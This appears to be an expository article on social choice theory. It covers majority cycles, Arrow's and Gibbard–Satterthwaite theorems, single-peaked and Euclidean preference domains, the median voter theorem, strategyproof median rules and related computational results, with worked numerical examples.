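# Single-peaked and geometric preference domains in social choice, and how well real preferences fit them

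## Voting, majority cycles and restrictions on preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, such as an electorate choosing a president or housemates setting a thermostat. The field is famous for its impossibility theorems, which prove that no procedure can have all of a few attractive properties. The best known of these theorems assume that people may hold any preferences at all. Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists, and more recently computer scientists, have worked out what becomes possible when preferences are restricted. The most familiar restriction is single-peakedness, in which the alternatives lie along a line and each person has a favourite point on it and, on either side of that point, likes alternatives less the further away they are. Geometric models extend this to two or more dimensions, where a voter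 prefers alternatives nearer to an ideal point. The set of preferences that a restriction allows is called a preference domain. Researchers study what follows mathematically from assuming a particular domain, and whether people's actual preferences belong to it.

### Rankings, profiles and majorities

The vocabulary here follows the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022). An alternative is an option open to the group. A ranking lists all the alternatives from best to worst without ties, so abc means that a voter likes a best, b next and c least. There are six possible rankings of three alternatives and more than 3.6 million of ten. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings.

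A profile's majority relation records, for each pair of alternatives, which one more voters prefer. An alternative that beats every other in these head-to-head comparisons is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect such an alternative whenever one exists. With an even number of voters, two alternatives can tie, and an alternative that loses to no other is called a weak Condorcet winner.

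There may be no Condorcet winner at all. Condorcet's own example needs only three voters, with the rankings abc, bca and cab.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | abc, cab | bca | a wins, 2 to 1 |
| b against c | abc, bca | cab | b wins, 2 to 1 |
| c against a | bca, cab | abc | c wins, 2 to 1 |

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other alternative.

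A cycle causes a practical problem for any body that votes on proposals in successive pairs. If the chair puts a against b first, a wins and then loses to c. Starting with b against c leads to a, and starting with a against c leads to b, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, thought he saw this pattern in the United States Congress of the late 1940s, which was considering three options for federal school funding: none, funding for public schools only, and funding for both public and parochial schools.

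Whether a majority cycle occurs can also depend on a single voter. If a second voter with the ranking abc joins the three above, a beats b by three votes to one and ties with c, so a becomes a weak Condorcet winner.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One might blame majority voting and look for a better method. Arrow's paper, published in 1950, closed off most of that search. He asked for a procedure that takes in any profile and gives back a collective ranking, and he set conditions on it. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) there are five:

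- The procedure must handle every possible profile.
- Its output must be a genuine ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y.
- Nobody may be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The collective order of x and y must depend only on how people rank x against y.

Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives no procedure meets all five. Majority voting meets the last three and fails on the cycle.

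The final condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious, and Arrow motivated it with a points system like those used by clubs. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y, whom all three voters rank below x, is removed and the votes are scored again, x and z tie, even though no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

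Arrow's proof for two people and three alternatives is short. Suppose the two people disagree about x and y, and the procedure sides with person 1, who prefers x. By independence, it must side with person 1 whenever person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 prefers y to x, wherever they rank z. The procedure must handle every profile, including the one in which person 1 reports xyz and person 2 reports yzx. Here the group puts x above y by supposition, and y above z because both people do, so it must put x above z, although person 2 prefers z to x. Person 1 therefore prevails on that pair too. Arrow repeated the argument with other rankings to show that person 1 prevails on every pair and is therefore a dictator.

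To avoid this, the procedure must declare a tie whenever the two people disagree about a pair. Suppose person 1 reports xyz and person 2 reports zxy. Both prefer x to y, so the procedure must rank x above y. They disagree about y and z, so those two must tie, which puts x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so those two must tie as well, which is a contradiction.

Each step of the argument applies the procedure to a particular pair of rankings, so the argument fails if enough of those rankings can never occur. *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) recounts that Arrow at first required unrestricted rankings of only one set of three alternatives. Julian Blau discovered in 1957 that this was not enough when there are more than three alternatives in total. Arrow then adopted the condition that every profile is possible, which is now standard even though the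 theorem holds under weaker conditions.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Arrow wanted a whole collective ranking. A group that needs only a winner could ask for less, but its voters may still lie about their preferences. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get an outcome he or she prefers by reporting a false ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved a limit on such rules, which Conitzer and Walsh state in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. If a rule always names a single winner from three or more alternatives, and preferences are unrestricted, then either one fixed voter's favourite always wins, or some alternative can never win, or the rule is open to manipulation.

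Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* uses the three-voter cycle to show how a voter can gain by lying. Suppose the rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and a otherwise. The honest ballots abc, bca and cab produce a cycle, so a wins, which is the worst result for the voter whose ranking is bca. If this voter reports cab instead, c beats both a and b by two votes to one, and the voter gets their second choice.

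A rule counts as manipulable even if only one voter in one profile could gain this way. In Bonanno's example, one privileged voter never has a reason to lie, but the other two sometimes do. The theorem therefore does not show how often such opportunities arise, and Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that some democrats see no great harm in strategic voting. They worry about it themselves because it favours the well informed, wastes effort and hides how popular the losing alternatives were. Adding chance to the rule does not help much. Gibbard later showed that, with unrestricted preferences, a strategyproof lottery must be a random mixture of rules in which only one ballot matters and rules in which only two alternatives can win.

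### Dropping the assumption that any ranking may occur

Arrow demanded generality because someone who designs a procedure without knowing anything about people's tastes has to prepare for all of them. This argument doesn't apply if the designer does know something about those tastes. Arrow himself wrote that if he kept his other conditions and still rejected comparisons of welfare between people, the only condition he could relax was the wide range of admissible preferences. There are other ways to avoid his impossibility theorem, such as letting voters grade the options instead of ranking them, but restricting preferences leads to single-peaked and geometric models.

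A restricted domain allows only some of the possible preferences. Economists usually define it as a set of permitted rankings from which each voter draws. Elkind and colleagues define it more broadly as a set of permitted profiles, so whether one voter's ranking is acceptable can depend on what the others report.

Some restrictions on preferences do not help. Suppose that people are dividing goods among themselves and each cares only about his or her own share. With a single good, this limits preferences severely, because everyone wants more of it. Arrow showed that with just two goods, the restriction is no longer enough to avoid the impossibility. Let two people divide ten units of each good, and consider three divisions that give the first person 5 and 1 units, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3. None of these bundles contains at least as much of both goods as another, and the same holds for what is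 left to the second person. Either person could therefore rank the three divisions in any order, even if both are selfish, so the impossibility still holds.

Other restrictions also work well. The most direct is to admit only profiles that have a Condorcet winner and to elect that winner. This rule is strategyproof on this domain. Suppose that a wins when everyone is honest, and that a voter who prefers b to a could make b win by lying. Since a won, a majority prefers a to b, and the liar is not part of it. That majority remains after the lie, so b still loses to a and cannot be the Condorcet winner. The weakness of this restriction is that it assumes a Condorcet winner exists without giving a reason to expect one. A domain such as the single-peaked one, which Duncan Black described in 1948, starts from assumptions about the alternatives and the voters, and the existence of a Condorcet winner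 follows from them.

### One axis fixed in advance, or some axis for the profile

An axis is an ordering of the alternatives along a line. The claim that preferences are single-peaked can mean that everybody's ranking fits a particular axis known beforehand, such as the numerical order of tax rates when a committee is choosing one. It can also mean only that, once the rankings have been collected, at least one axis fits them all. People who study election ballots can often test only this weaker claim, because no order of the candidates was specified in advance.

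With three alternatives the difference is easy to see. On the axis a, b, c, a single-peaked voter can rank a or c last, but not b, which is in the middle. That allows four of the six rankings, and each voter may hold any of the four regardless of what the others hold. If the axis is left open, every ranking fits some axis, so only combinations of rankings can be excluded. Any two of the three voters in Condorcet's cycle fit a common axis. No axis fits all three, as Morreau (2025) invites readers to check in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*. Each of a, b and c is ranked last by one of the voters, so none of them can go in the middle. The number of axes to try also grows fast with the number of alternatives. Counting an axis and its mirror image as one, there are 3 for three alternatives and 1,814,400 for ten.

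Strategyproofness depends on whether the axis is fixed in advance or only assumed to exist. Suppose the honest rankings are abc, bca and cba. They fit the axis a, b, c, and b is the Condorcet winner. If the third voter reports cab instead, the result is Condorcet's cycle, and if the rule resolves that cycle in favour of c, the voter gets their first choice instead of b. Officials can reject the ballot cab if they announced the axis beforehand, because it ranks the middle alternative last, but they have no grounds to do so if they assumed only that some axis would exist. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, proved a general result of this kind: if preferences are single-peaked on an unspecified axis, every institution that is proof against misreporting by groups as well as by individuals is dictatorial. This is consistent with the short proof above, which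 considers only misreports that keep the profile inside the domain.

*A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) describes earlier work on domains that admit several specified axes at once. The strategyproof rules on these domains are partly like a dictatorship and partly like the median rule, which picks the favourite of the voter in the middle of the line.

### Useful, exactly true, or close enough

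Writers on these models sometimes fail to distinguish three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a domain is mathematically useful, that people's preferences fit it, and that they fit it well enough for a decision rule to work.

Theorems can show why single-peaked preferences would be useful, and they remain true even if nobody has such preferences. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that we cannot make voters' preferences single-peaked when they are not. They observe that declaring ballots invalid when they are not single-peaked would merely force those voters to misreport their preferences. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) adds that whoever designs the voting rule has to know which domain the voters' preferences belong to, and often does not.

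Whether preferences fit an axis exactly is an empirical question, and the condition is very demanding. In an election with thousands of ballots, a few eccentric or careless ones are enough to violate it. Yet a failure of exact fit may not produce a majority cycle. Suppose that three of five voters have the ranking abc, one has bca and one has cab. No axis fits these rankings, because each alternative comes last for some voter. But a beats b by four to one and c by three to two, and b beats c by four to one, so there is no cycle.

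Whether preferences fit a domain closely enough to avoid majority cycles depends on how the misfits are spread and on how many voters there are. In a simulation published in 1969, R. G. Niemi drew rankings of three alternatives at random and varied the share of voters who were single-peaked on a common axis. According to *Partial Single-Peakedness*, which supplied the theoretical explanation that Niemi's paper lacked, a consistent majority ranking became more likely as that share rose and as the group grew. This agrees with several studies that found cycles to be rare in real elections. Cycles remain possible, though, and in a small committee one voter can still create one in an otherwise orderly profile.

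Whether a profile is close enough to single-peaked also depends on what the voting rule is for. The honest profile abc, bca and cba is single-peaked on its axis and has a clear Condorcet winner, which is enough to find out what the majority prefers. But under a rule that accepts any ballot and settles cycles in favour of c, the third voter still has a reason to lie.

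## Single-peaked preferences on one line: what is proved

The best-known results on single-peaked preferences assume an exact fit to one axis. Suppose a council is choosing among budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million, with the numerical order as the axis. Under the formal definition of single-peakedness, which goes back to Black's 1948 paper, a voter whose favourite alternative, or peak, is p must rank x above y whenever x lies between p and y on the axis.

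The ranking 30, 40, 50, 20, 10 meets this condition. The councillor can prefer 50 to 20, even though 20 is nearer to 30, because the condition does not restrict how the councillor compares alternatives on opposite sides of the peak. It depends only on the order of the alternatives, not on the distances between them. The ranking 30, 40, 10, 20, 50 fails because the councillor puts 20 below 10, although 20 lies between 10 and the peak at 30.

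Elkind and colleagues prove that two other tests are equivalent. A ranking fails the first if it has a valley, meaning an alternative that the voter ranks below two others, one on each side of it. The second requires the voter's top two alternatives, top three, and so on each to form an unbroken stretch of the axis. In the failing ranking, the top three are 30, 40 and 10, with a gap at 20. Either test implies that only the two ends of the axis can come last. Of the 120 possible rankings of five alternatives, 16 pass.

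### The median voter theorem

Suppose seven councillors have their peaks at 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50. The fourth councillor is the median voter, so by the median voter theorem their favourite, 30, is the Condorcet winner.

In a vote between 30 and any smaller budget, say 20, the median councillor prefers 30, which is that councillor's peak. The three councillors to the right have peaks above 30, so 30 lies between their peaks and 20. Because their preferences are single-peaked, they also prefer 30, which gives it four votes out of seven. Against a larger budget, the same argument applies to the median councillor and the three to the left. It also works for other peaks and any odd number of voters, because the median voter and everyone on one side always make up a majority.

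The proof uses only the peaks, so the council can find its Condorcet winner by asking each member for one number. The distance between the winner and the other peaks doesn't matter. If the two councillors at the top end wanted 500 million instead of 50 million, the winner would still be 30 million.

With an even number of voters there are two middle peaks, and every alternative from one to the other is a weak Condorcet winner. If six councillors have peaks at 10, 10, 20, 40, 40 and 50, then 20, 30 and 40 all qualify, although 30 is nobody's favourite.

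### Why majorities cannot cycle

Single-peaked preferences also guarantee that there is no majority cycle among the alternatives below the Condorcet winner, which the existence of a winner alone does not guarantee. Removing the winner from every ranking leaves the rankings single-peaked, because deleting an alternative cannot create a valley. The theorem therefore applies again and gives a second-placed alternative, then a third, until all are ranked. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 211 voters and four candidates in the order A, B, C, D, with 50, 51, 90 and 20 first places respectively. The median voter, the 106th from the left, supports C. Once C is removed the median voter supports B, and once B is also removed, A, so the majority ranking is C, B, A, D.

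A more direct argument rules out a majority cycle of three alternatives. One of the three, m, lies between the other two on the axis. In a cycle, some alternative x beats m, and the third alternative, y, beats x. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so some voter prefers y to x and x to m. That voter ranks m last of the three, which single-peakedness forbids.

With an odd number of voters, majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one requiring it to handle every profile. The majority ranking is also single-peaked on the axis, though it may differ from every voter's ranking. For example, on the axis a, b, c, d, voters with the rankings abcd, bcda and cbad produce the majority ranking bcad.

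Black's result still holds if a voter is indifferent between one alternative to the left of the peak and one to the right, but it can fail if a voter is indifferent between alternatives on the same side. Elkind and colleagues give an example from Peter Fishburn, on the axis a, b, c. One voter has the ranking bac, two have cba, and two like a best and are indifferent between b and c. Then b beats a by three to two, a beats c by three to two, and c beats b by two to one. This is a problem for real elections, where many voters rank only a few candidates. If the unranked candidates are treated as tied, ballots can fit an axis with same-side ties allowed and still produce a cycle.

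### The median, the average and honest reports

Now suppose the council can choose any amount from 0 to 100 million, and three councillors have ideal budgets of 20, 30 and 70 million. If the council takes the average of their reports, honest reports give 40 million. The second councillor can get their ideal budget of 30 million by reporting 0 instead.

If the council takes the median instead, honest reports give 30. The first councillor would like less, but any report below 30 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 30 raises it. The third would like more, but can only leave the median unchanged or lower it. In general, voters can move the median only by reporting a peak on the opposite side of it from their true peak, which moves the outcome away from what they want. Groups of voters cannot gain by misreporting together either. These results assume that the axis is fixed in advance.

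Hervé Moulin asked in 1980 which other rules have this property. Suppose that there are n voters, that the rule must treat them all alike, and that it must never choose an outcome when everyone prefers some other one. Moulin proved that the strategyproof rules of this kind are exactly those of the form

outcome = median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where p₁ to pₙ are the reported peaks and the α's are n − 1 extra votes that whoever designs the rule fixes beforehand. Economists call the extra votes phantom voters. For reports of 20, 30 and 70 there are two of them, and the designer's choice makes a large difference:

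| Fixed votes | All five numbers in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 20, 30, 70 | 20, the lowest report |
| 0 and 100 | 0, 20, 30, 70, 100 | 30, the ordinary median |
| 100 and 100 | 20, 30, 70, 100, 100 | 70, the highest report |
| 40 and 60 | 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 | 40 |
| 33⅓ and 66⅔ | 20, 30, 33⅓, 66⅔, 70 | 33⅓ |

The argument for honesty still holds when fixed votes are added, because nobody can change them. There are fewer fixed votes than voters, so if all the voters agree on a budget, they get it. If the designer need not respect unanimous preferences, n + 1 fixed votes are possible. These outnumber the voters, so if they are all at 50, the outcome is always 50.

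The fixed votes are the outcomes when some voters report the top end of the scale and the rest report the bottom. If exactly one voter reports the top end, the outcome is the lowest fixed vote; if two do, it is the second lowest, and so on. Choosing the outcomes in these extreme cases therefore determines the outcome in every other case. Evenly spaced fixed votes, as in the last row, give the same outcome as the average in all the extreme cases and approximate it elsewhere, so a council that likes the average can use a rule close to it that nobody can manipulate.

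This freedom comes from the axis. Campbell and Kelly showed that, on the much larger domain of all profiles with a Condorcet winner, electing that winner is the only strategyproof, non-dictatorial rule under which every alternative can win, provided the number of voters is odd. Not every one-dimensional domain allows this freedom, either. When choosing where to put a polluting factory on a road, for example, each resident may have a worst location and prefer locations farther from it. Majorities still cannot cycle, but under any strategyproof rule at most two locations can ever win.

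Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, show that strategyproofness can also imply single-peakedness. They consider two rules, one that picks the lowest reported peak on the axis and one that picks the highest. They prove that, when every alternative is the favourite in some permitted ranking, both rules are strategyproof if and only if every permitted ranking is single-peaked.

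The councillor with the ranking 30, 40, 10, 20, 50 shows why. If everyone else reports 20 and the rule chooses the lowest report, the councillor's honest report of 30 leads to 20. Reporting 10 instead leads to 10, which the councillor prefers to 20. Anyone whose ranking has a valley has a similar opportunity to gain by misreporting under one of the two rules. The theorem also covers alternatives arranged on a branching tree, with one such rule for each end point of the tree.

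### Puppe's argument for the single-peaked domain

Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, argues that the popularity of single-peaked preferences is not an accident of history, even though other sets of rankings also rule out majority cycles. He considers sets of rankings that never produce a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd. Such a set is single-peaked on some axis if it meets three further requirements. Every alternative must be first in at least one ranking, some ranking must be the exact reverse of another, and it must be possible to turn any ranking into any other by swapping two neighbouring alternatives at a time without leaving the set.

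Larger cycle-free sets exist. With four, five and six alternatives, the largest contain 9, 20 and 45 rankings, compared with 8, 16 and 32 for the single-peaked domain. Some of these sets meet the requirements about reversal and swapping, so by Puppe's theorem they must fail the first requirement. This means at least one alternative can never be anybody's favourite, which would be a strange assumption to make about the candidates in an election.

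Puppe calls the result a conditional defence of single-peakedness, since it doesn't show that people have such preferences. He adds that, by the same result, doubts about single-peakedness become doubts about whether consistent majorities exist at all. This second claim goes further than the theorem, which is about a guarantee covering every profile that voters could form from the permitted rankings. A particular electorate can lack any common axis and still have no cycle, as in the earlier example with five voters.

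### Small patterns that exclude every axis

Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that a profile fits no axis if and only if it contains at least one of two small patterns. In the first, three voters each rank a different one of three alternatives below the other two, so none of the three can go in the middle of the axis. Condorcet's cycle is an example of this pattern.

The second pattern needs only two voters and four alternatives. One voter ranks a and d above b, and b above c. The other ranks c and d above b, and b above a. The rankings dabc and dcba are an example in which both voters have the same favourite, d. Each of a and c is ranked last by one voter, so they must be at the ends of any shared axis. If the axis is a, b, d, c, the first voter has a valley at b, and if it is a, d, b, c, the second voter does, so no axis works for both.

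A profile is single-peaked if and only if it contains neither pattern. Two or three ballots are therefore always enough to explain a failure, however large the electorate. For example, if 4,000 voters rank the candidates abc, 3,000 rank them bac and 2,999 rank them cba, all of them fit the axis a, b, c. If a 10,000th voter submits acb, then each of the three candidates comes last on some ballot and no axis fits. That ballot hardly changes the election, since b still beats a by 5,999 votes to 4,001 and c by 7,000 to 3,000.

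An exact fit is even harder with more candidates. Ten candidates form 120 groups of three, and each group must include one candidate whom no voter ranks last among the three. A single voter can cause a failure, so we can infer little about how most voters think from a failed yes-or-no test.

The two patterns also differ in what they imply for majority voting. Puppe notes that when the number of voters is odd, the absence of the first pattern is enough to prevent majority cycles. A profile with an odd number of voters that contains only the second pattern therefore has no common axis, but it still avoids majority cycles, which is the reason most people want an axis.

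### Finding the axis

In 1986, John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published an efficient method for finding an axis without trying every possible one. Later researchers found faster methods. Elkind and colleagues describe one that builds the axis from the outside inwards, with a running time that grows in proportion to the number of voters multiplied by the number of alternatives.

Take three voters with the rankings edbca, edcba and decab. Only a and b are ranked last, so they go at the two ends. (If three different alternatives had been ranked last, the search would have ended there with the answer no.) All three voters rank c last among c, d and e, so c goes next to one of the ends. The first voter ranks b above c and c above a. If c stood beside b, it would lie between b and this voter's favourite, e, and the voter's preferences would have a valley at c. So c goes beside a. Either order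 of d and e fits all three rankings, so the line is a, c, d, e, b or a, c, e, d, b.

Ballots typically fit more than one axis. Whenever all voters rank the same group of alternatives above all the rest, reversing that group's order on a valid axis gives another valid axis, and repeating such reversals produces all of them. In a nine-alternative example by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, three ballots fit 16 different axes. So anyone who recovers a left-to-right order of candidates from ballots should check whether other orders also fit.

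### Easier computation and shorter questionnaires

Some attractive voting rules, including the Kemeny and Young rules, are NP-hard to compute. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most of the voters' pairwise comparisons, counted across all voters. The Young rule chooses the alternative that can be made a weak Condorcet winner by removing the fewest voters.

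The difficulty disappears on a single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters. Majority preference then has no cycles, so it gives a ranking of the alternatives, which is also the Kemeny ranking. The median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner, so it wins under the Young rule with no voters removed. It also wins under Dodgson's rule, which elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps in voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner.

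The Chamberlin–Courant rule seeks a committee of fixed size that maximizes voters' total satisfaction with their favourite member. This is NP-hard with unrestricted preferences, but when preferences are single-peaked, an algorithm can build the committee from left to right along the axis. Voters can switch to a newly added member only if their favourite so far was the previous rightmost member. A voter who switched from someone further left would rank the previous rightmost member below both the old favourite and the new one, and single-peaked preferences have no such valley. The algorithm can therefore work out each addition from the previous one instead of comparing all possible committees.

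Monroe's rule also requires each member to represent an equal share of the voters. Maximizing total satisfaction under this rule remains hard even on a line for some ways of scoring satisfaction. For the most common scoring, based on positions in the ranking, the problem was still open when Elkind and colleagues wrote in 2022.

Knowing the axis also reduces the number of questions needed to learn a voter's complete ranking. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, counts questions of the form "do you prefer x or y?". For m alternatives, the number needed grows like m log m if preferences are unrestricted, but m − 1 questions are enough if preferences are single-peaked on a known axis. One asks the voter to compare the two ends of the axis, puts the loser in the lowest open place in the ranking, and repeats with the remaining alternatives. For ten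 alternatives this takes 9 questions, whereas an arbitrary ranking can require at least 22.

If the axis is unknown but another voter's full ranking is available, the number of pairwise comparisons needed to learn a voter's ranking still grows only in proportion to m, the number of alternatives. It falls to about log m if the alternatives have known numerical positions and voters rank them strictly by distance. Knowing each voter's peak is enough to find the winner.

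This saving depends on the assumption being true, and the answers cannot show that it is false. The councillor whose real ranking is 30, 40, 10, 20, 50 would give answers that fill the ranking from the bottom up with 50, 10, 20 and then 40, so the record would show 30, 40, 20, 10, 50. The valley at 20 would be missing from the record even though the councillor answered every question truthfully.

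### Manipulation and paradoxes that remain on a line

Computer scientists sometimes regard computational hardness as a protection against manipulation, because a coalition that cannot work out how to manipulate an election may give up. Single-peakedness removes some of these protections. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against one alternative, and the alternative with the fewest vetoes wins. When votes carry different weights, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a coalition can make a given alternative win. With single-peaked preferences, voters can veto only the two ends of the line, and the problem becomes easy. It stays hard for the Borda rule, which gives points for positions in the ranking, and for the single transferable vote. Even for these rules, hardness means only that some cases are difficult, so it is a weak guarantee against manipulation.

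The single transferable vote has a more troubling weakness. In its single-winner form, the count eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until one candidate remains. Consider 25 voters on the axis a, b, c:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| abc | 8 |
| bac | 2 |
| bca | 5 |
| cba | 10 |

Candidate b has only seven first places and is eliminated first, and c then beats a by 15 votes to 10. If two of the abc voters stay at home, a has only six first places and is eliminated instead. Those six ballots pass to b, who beats c by 13 to 10. The two absentees prefer b to c, so they gain by not voting. Candidate b is the Condorcet winner in both cases.

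Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, studied how often a group of voters could gain in this way. Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner are immune on a line. Under the single transferable vote, the share of simulated profiles in which some group could gain rose with the number of alternatives, reaching about 95 per cent with nine. This share depends on how one draws the profiles, and was highest when voters' peaks were spread evenly over the alternatives.

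It also measures opportunities that someone with full knowledge of the ballots could spot, not the odds facing a voter who simply stays at home. In Mohsin's simulations with five alternatives, groups of three of the most favourably placed voters gained by staying at home in about 14 per cent of profiles and lost in about 1 per cent. In the rest, their absence made no difference.

The Coombs method, a small change to the rule, avoids the problem in the example. It eliminates the candidate who comes last on the most ballots, and on a single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters it always elects the Condorcet winner. Here a comes last on 15 ballots and is eliminated first, and then b beats c by 15 to 10.

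Electing several people at once can also exclude the centre candidate. Calver and colleagues describe a two-seat election with 61 voters and five candidates on the axis A, B, C, D, E. There are 20 ballots BACDE, 10 CBADE, 11 CDEBA and 20 DECBA. If each voter supports their top two candidates, D gets 31 votes, B gets 30 and C gets 21, so B and D win. Yet C would beat either of them head to head by 41 votes to 20.

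## Preferences in several dimensions: definitions and how much each model rules out

Many alternatives differ in more than one respect. Two parties can agree about taxes and disagree about immigration, and two budgets with the same total can divide the money differently among schools, roads and parks. Geometric models give each attribute its own dimension and place every alternative and every voter's ideal point in the resulting space.

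### Euclidean preferences and the regions of the plane

A profile is d-Euclidean if its voters and alternatives can be placed in d-dimensional space so that each voter prefers a to b exactly when a is closer in straight-line distance. As with an unspecified axis, the positions don't have to be known in advance. Elkind and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who introduced the one-dimensional version in 1950, and to Bennett and Hays, who studied several dimensions in 1960.

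Suppose the alternatives have fixed positions on a plane. For any two of them, a and b, the points equally far from both form the perpendicular bisector of the segment from a to b. Voters prefer whichever of the two is on their side of this line. The bisectors of all the pairs cut the plane into regions. Voters in the same region have the same ranking, while voters in different regions disagree about at least one pair.

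When three alternatives a, b and c are the corners of a triangle, the perpendicular bisectors of its sides all pass through one point, because a point that is equally far from a and b, and equally far from b and c, is also equally far from a and c. The three bisectors divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking, so the two-dimensional model rules out nothing when there are only three alternatives. Condorcet's three voters fit the model, so Euclidean preferences in two dimensions do not prevent majority cycles.

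With four alternatives, the six bisectors divide the plane into 18 regions, so 6 of the 24 rankings are impossible. We can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time on an empty plane, which is a single region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every point where it crosses earlier lines. Three lines meet at each of four points, one for each group of three alternatives, and each of these points adds two regions. Two lines meet at each of three other points, such as the one where the bisector of a and b crosses the bisector of c and d, and each of these adds one region. The total is 1 + 6 + 8 + 3 = 18.

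The positions of a, b, c and d determine which six rankings are impossible. If d lies inside the triangle formed by a, b and c, no voter can have any of the six rankings that put d last, because from any point on the plane at least one corner of the triangle is farther away than d.

### Other distances, and a budget that divides them

Straight-line distance is one of the l_p distances, which are defined for any p of at least 1. The l_p distance between two points is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences on each dimension, each raised to the power p. The l_1 distance is therefore the sum of the differences, and the l_2 distance is the straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest difference counts for more, and the l_∞ distance is the largest difference alone. On a plane, the points at equal distance from an ideal point form a diamond under l_1, a circle under l_2 and a square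 under l_∞. In one dimension, all three distances are the same.

Elkind and colleagues suggest that the l_1 distance may suit politics, where the dimensions are often separate issues, and that the l_∞ distance would suit pessimistic voters who judge a candidate by the issue on which they disagree most. They add that researchers have done little work on preferences based on these two distances.

The choice of distance measure matters even when a voter's ideal point is known. Suppose a voter wants to spend 50 per cent of a budget on schools, 30 per cent on roads and 20 per cent on parks, but must choose among three other budgets.

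| Budget | Differences from the ideal | l_1 distance | l_2 distance | Smallest ratio to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 30, 29) | −9, 0, +9 | 18 | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| (43, 40, 17) | −7, +10, −3 | 20 | 12.6 | 0.85 |
| (43, 26, 31) | −7, −4, +11 | 22 | 13.6 | 0.86 |

A voter who uses l_1 distance picks (41, 30, 29), and one who uses l_2 distance picks (43, 40, 17) by a narrow margin. The last column uses Leontief utility, which is the smallest ratio of an item's amount to its ideal amount and does not depend on distance. A voter with Leontief utility picks (43, 26, 31), where no item falls more than 14 per cent short of its ideal. The extra 11 points for parks matter to this voter only because they leave less money for the other items.

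The l_∞ distances are 9, 10 and 11, so a voter who uses l_∞ makes the same choice as one who uses l_1. This always happens with three shares of a fixed total. The differences must add up to zero, so the largest in absolute value is as big as the other two combined, and the l_1 distance is twice the l_∞ distance. Choices among three-part budgets therefore cannot be used to find out which of the two distances people use. Two independent issues are enough. From an ideal point at (0, 0), the point (3, 3) is nearer than (0, 4) under l_∞ (3 versus 4) but farther away under l_1 (6 versus 4).

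All these distances treat the dimensions as equally important. If every voter cares more about schools than about parks, stretching the schools dimension can represent this, but no single stretching can represent voters who differ in which item they care about most.

### Single-crossing preferences and the one-dimensional case

On a line, preferences based on distance are more restricted than single-peaked ones. The ranking 30, 40, 50, 20, 10 from the council example is single-peaked, but a councillor who simply prefers nearer amounts cannot hold it. Preferring 30 to 40 requires an ideal budget below 35 million, and preferring 50 to 20 requires one above 35 million. The 1-Euclidean definition still admits this ranking, because the alternatives can be placed elsewhere on the line, for instance with 10 and 20 much farther to the left. However, a set of rankings is 1-Euclidean only if the same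 positions work for all the voters at once.

The single-crossing restriction orders the voters instead of the alternatives. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of alternatives, preferences switch at most once along the order. Economists use this condition in models of income tax, where voters are ordered by income. If someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, then everyone poorer plausibly does too, since they gain more from redistribution.

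When the number of voters is odd, the middle voter in the line has the same ranking as the majority. If this voter prefers a to b, so does everyone on at least one side, and together they form a majority. Single-peaked profiles don't guarantee that any voter's ranking matches the majority's.

Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. Voters with the rankings abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in that order, but each alternative comes last once, so they are not single-peaked on any axis. The rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are all single-peaked on the axis c, b, a, d, but no ordering of these four voters is single-crossing. The two voters who prefer a to b (abcd and abdc) would have to stand together at one end of the line, and so would the two who prefer c to d (abcd and bacd), which is impossible with four voters.

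Every 1-Euclidean profile is both single-crossing and single-peaked. It is single-crossing because whether a voter prefers a to b depends only on which side of the midpoint between them the voter is on, so preferences over each pair switch at most once along the line. It is single-peaked because any alternative between a voter's favourite and a third alternative is nearer to the voter than the third is.

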